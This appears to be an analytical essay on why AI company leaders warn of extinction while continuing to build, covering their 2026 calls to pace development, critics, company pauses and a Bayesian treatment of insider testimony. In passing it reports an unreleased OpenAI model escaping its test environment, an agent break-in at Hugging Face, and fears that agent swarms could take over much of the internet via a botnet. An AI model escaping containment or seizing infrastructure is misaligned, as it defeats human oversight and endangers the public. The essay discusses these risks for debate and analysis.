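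*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The non-profit Palisade Research collected video testimonies from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes several of them. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Some participants said their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. The project exists to publicise such worries, so its videos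 can't establish how common these views are among insiders.

### The executives' calls to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei complained about "doomerism", whose language he found "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also wrote then that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

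Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

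Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing AI development does not mean halting it. He also wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States, partly by restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

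His rivals quickly agreed in general terms. Business Standard reports that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI too. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it with his own July proposal for a body that would test new models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

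The proposals became more specific in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree to cap their models' abilities until they can monitor the models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build one than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. The same day, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

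### The people who don't believe it

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." in 2024. He argues that today's language models lack basic abilities that animals have, such as understanding the physical world. He also argues that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, which humans got from evolution. The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without that desire, because power is useful for almost any task.

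LeCun is also among the critics who call the percentages gut feelings, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton has likewise said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", but he still told the BBC in September that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He and LeCun disagree about whether to be afraid.

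The psychologist Gary Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to do serious damage. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", but Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026.

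Some researchers regard the warnings as ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who had earlier criticised Pinker for playing down existential threats, argued in 2024 that hopes for superintelligence and fears of it come from the same group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. This origin wouldn't make the warnings false, but if many of the people giving them learned them from the same movement, their agreement is weaker evidence.

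The most common accusation is that the warnings are marketing. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions sceptics who think companies stress the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Some cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times think the biggest companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Coxon and several people in the Palisade videos denied that their fears were marketing, but their denials are weak evidence because people who were marketing would also deny it.

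### What the companies did

Both companies paused or withheld some of their work in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that Altman and Brockman said this had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI also withheld a model more powerful than the one it had just launched.

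Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report, adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The staffing figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people still work on improving the models' abilities.

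Both companies also launched new models in September. Anthropic released one ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on November 9. It went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The delay to its next model is about seven weeks, similar to the gap between its September and November releases, and smaller research projects continued in the meantime.

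The most detailed attack on Anthropic's delay is Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors that a delay of more than a month was one of the risks of buying its shares. The blogger believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. That seems a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, and Anthropic made it before the listing.

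Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that everyone wait four to six times as long. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's wait is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 km/h. If dangerous capabilities were six model generations away, as he supposes, the waits would add only 12 weeks.

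### Four explanations

One explanation for why developers warn of extinction and keep building is that no company can stop the race by quitting alone. Suppose five companies are each about a year away from a dangerous system. If one stops, the other four still get there in about a year, and the company that stopped has lost its influence over what happens next. Coxon thinks many of his former colleagues at Anthropic reason this way. Politics also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

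But a race doesn't force every company to go as fast as it can. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies were exaggerating how far this was "a pure coordination problem", and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". OpenAI remained a leading company after its pauses, which supports his view. The race also doesn't explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and added another competitor.

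Some AI developers who warn of extinction keep building because they think careful builders should be among the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators fits this account well. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

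The objection is that a careful company that joins the race also speeds up everyone else. If the risk of extinction were 10% with careless companies in the lead and 6% with a careful one, joining would help only if the extra competition added less than four percentage points to the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others both to adopt its practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that those practices are still far from good enough.

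Sceptics' favourite explanation for these warnings is commercial interest, and the timing of Anthropic's share sale gives them some support. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Other facts fit the explanation badly. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Hubinger has admitted that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which would be poor advertising. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own warnings when he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would badly damage the companies' business. Commercial interest is probably a better explanation for some of the timing and wording of executives' warnings than for their staff's fear.

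The last explanation is that people say they believe in the danger but don't believe in it firmly enough to act. Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI have "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths. The five-year delay in the earlier example, which leads to five million deaths, would be worthwhile if it removed even a hundredth of that risk. So anyone who gives a 10% chance but opposes such a delay either thinks it would remove almost none of the risk, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead, or doesn't really believe the 10% figure.

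These explanations can all apply to different people in the same company, or even to one person on different days, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If every rival verifiably stopped | What private records would show |
|---|---|---|
| A race nobody can leave alone | The company would stop too | Fear of the technology and of rivals building it first |
| Careful builders should lead | It would slow down, but try to stay ahead | Efforts to get rivals to copy its safety practices |
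| Commercial interest | It would look for reasons to carry on | Staff discussing warnings as publicity |
| Weakly held beliefs | It would do whatever was convenient | Little discussion of extinction |

Rivals are unlikely to stop soon, but a serious bill in Congress would partly test whether a company keeps building only because they do. Such a company should welcome a 60-to-90-day wait that binds everyone, and should lobby for it as hard in private as in public. Court cases sometimes reveal internal messages that could show whether it did. An anonymous survey could show whether staff without shares are as worried as those with large holdings. Evidence of costly delays that a company never announced would also help, since those can't have been publicity.

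### How far insiders' concern is evidence of danger

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of extinction from AI is substantial, then learns that many people at the leading companies are worried. They think this worry was 80% likely if the risk is substantial and 50% likely if it isn't, because people in a new and powerful field might worry anyway. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the risk is substantial in 100, and insiders worry in 80 of those. Insiders also worry in 450 of the other 900. The risk is therefore substantial in 80 of the 530 worlds where insiders worry, or about 15%.

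The rise from 10% to 15% is modest, and the 15% is the chance that the risk is substantial, not the chance of extinction. By the same calculation, the 10% should have fallen to about 4% if insiders had not been worried. A sceptic who would have found their calm reassuring therefore has to treat their alarm as at least some evidence of danger.

The size of the change depends on how much more likely the warnings are if the danger is real than if it isn't. If warnings helped sell AI so well that insiders would be 75% likely to give them even without much danger, the 10% would rise only to about 11%. But many employees have reasons to keep quiet, including their careers and shares. If they were 30% likely to warn when the risk was substantial and 10% likely when it wasn't, their warnings would raise the 10% to 25%.

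Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than most cases because he gave up money, though it doesn't show that he was right. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He did gain a great deal of attention, with more than 125 million views of his resignation post.

Counting each signature as a separate piece of evidence would be a serious mistake. If each person's worry counted for as much as the finding in the first example, ten people who had formed their views completely independently would raise the 10% to 92%, but ten who all relied on the same essay would raise it only to 15%. The people issuing these warnings share many sources. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and colleagues at one company see the same internal results. Hinton, Hubinger and Nanda all mention 10%, but Hinton was asked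 about a figure that was already in the news.

Because insiders choose where they work, they may be more or less worried than a neutral group of experts. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so its staff probably worried more than most researchers before they arrived. But people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join, and some who do join come to agree and leave. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may know more, but many joined when the company was small and attracted mostly people who already feared AI.

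Insiders' private knowledge is a reason to take them seriously. The scientists who signed Szilard's petition in 1945 knew about a weapon the public had never heard of, and AI company staff see new models months before anyone else. Early access gives AI staff good evidence of how quickly AI is improving and how it misbehaves in tests, but not of how the rest of the world would respond.

AI developers don't entirely agree on why progress has sped up. Amodei says the recent acceleration comes mainly from AI helping to build AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Both could be right about their own companies. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which supports Amodei's account of his own company. Repeated measurements like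 this at several companies would be more useful than more signed warnings.
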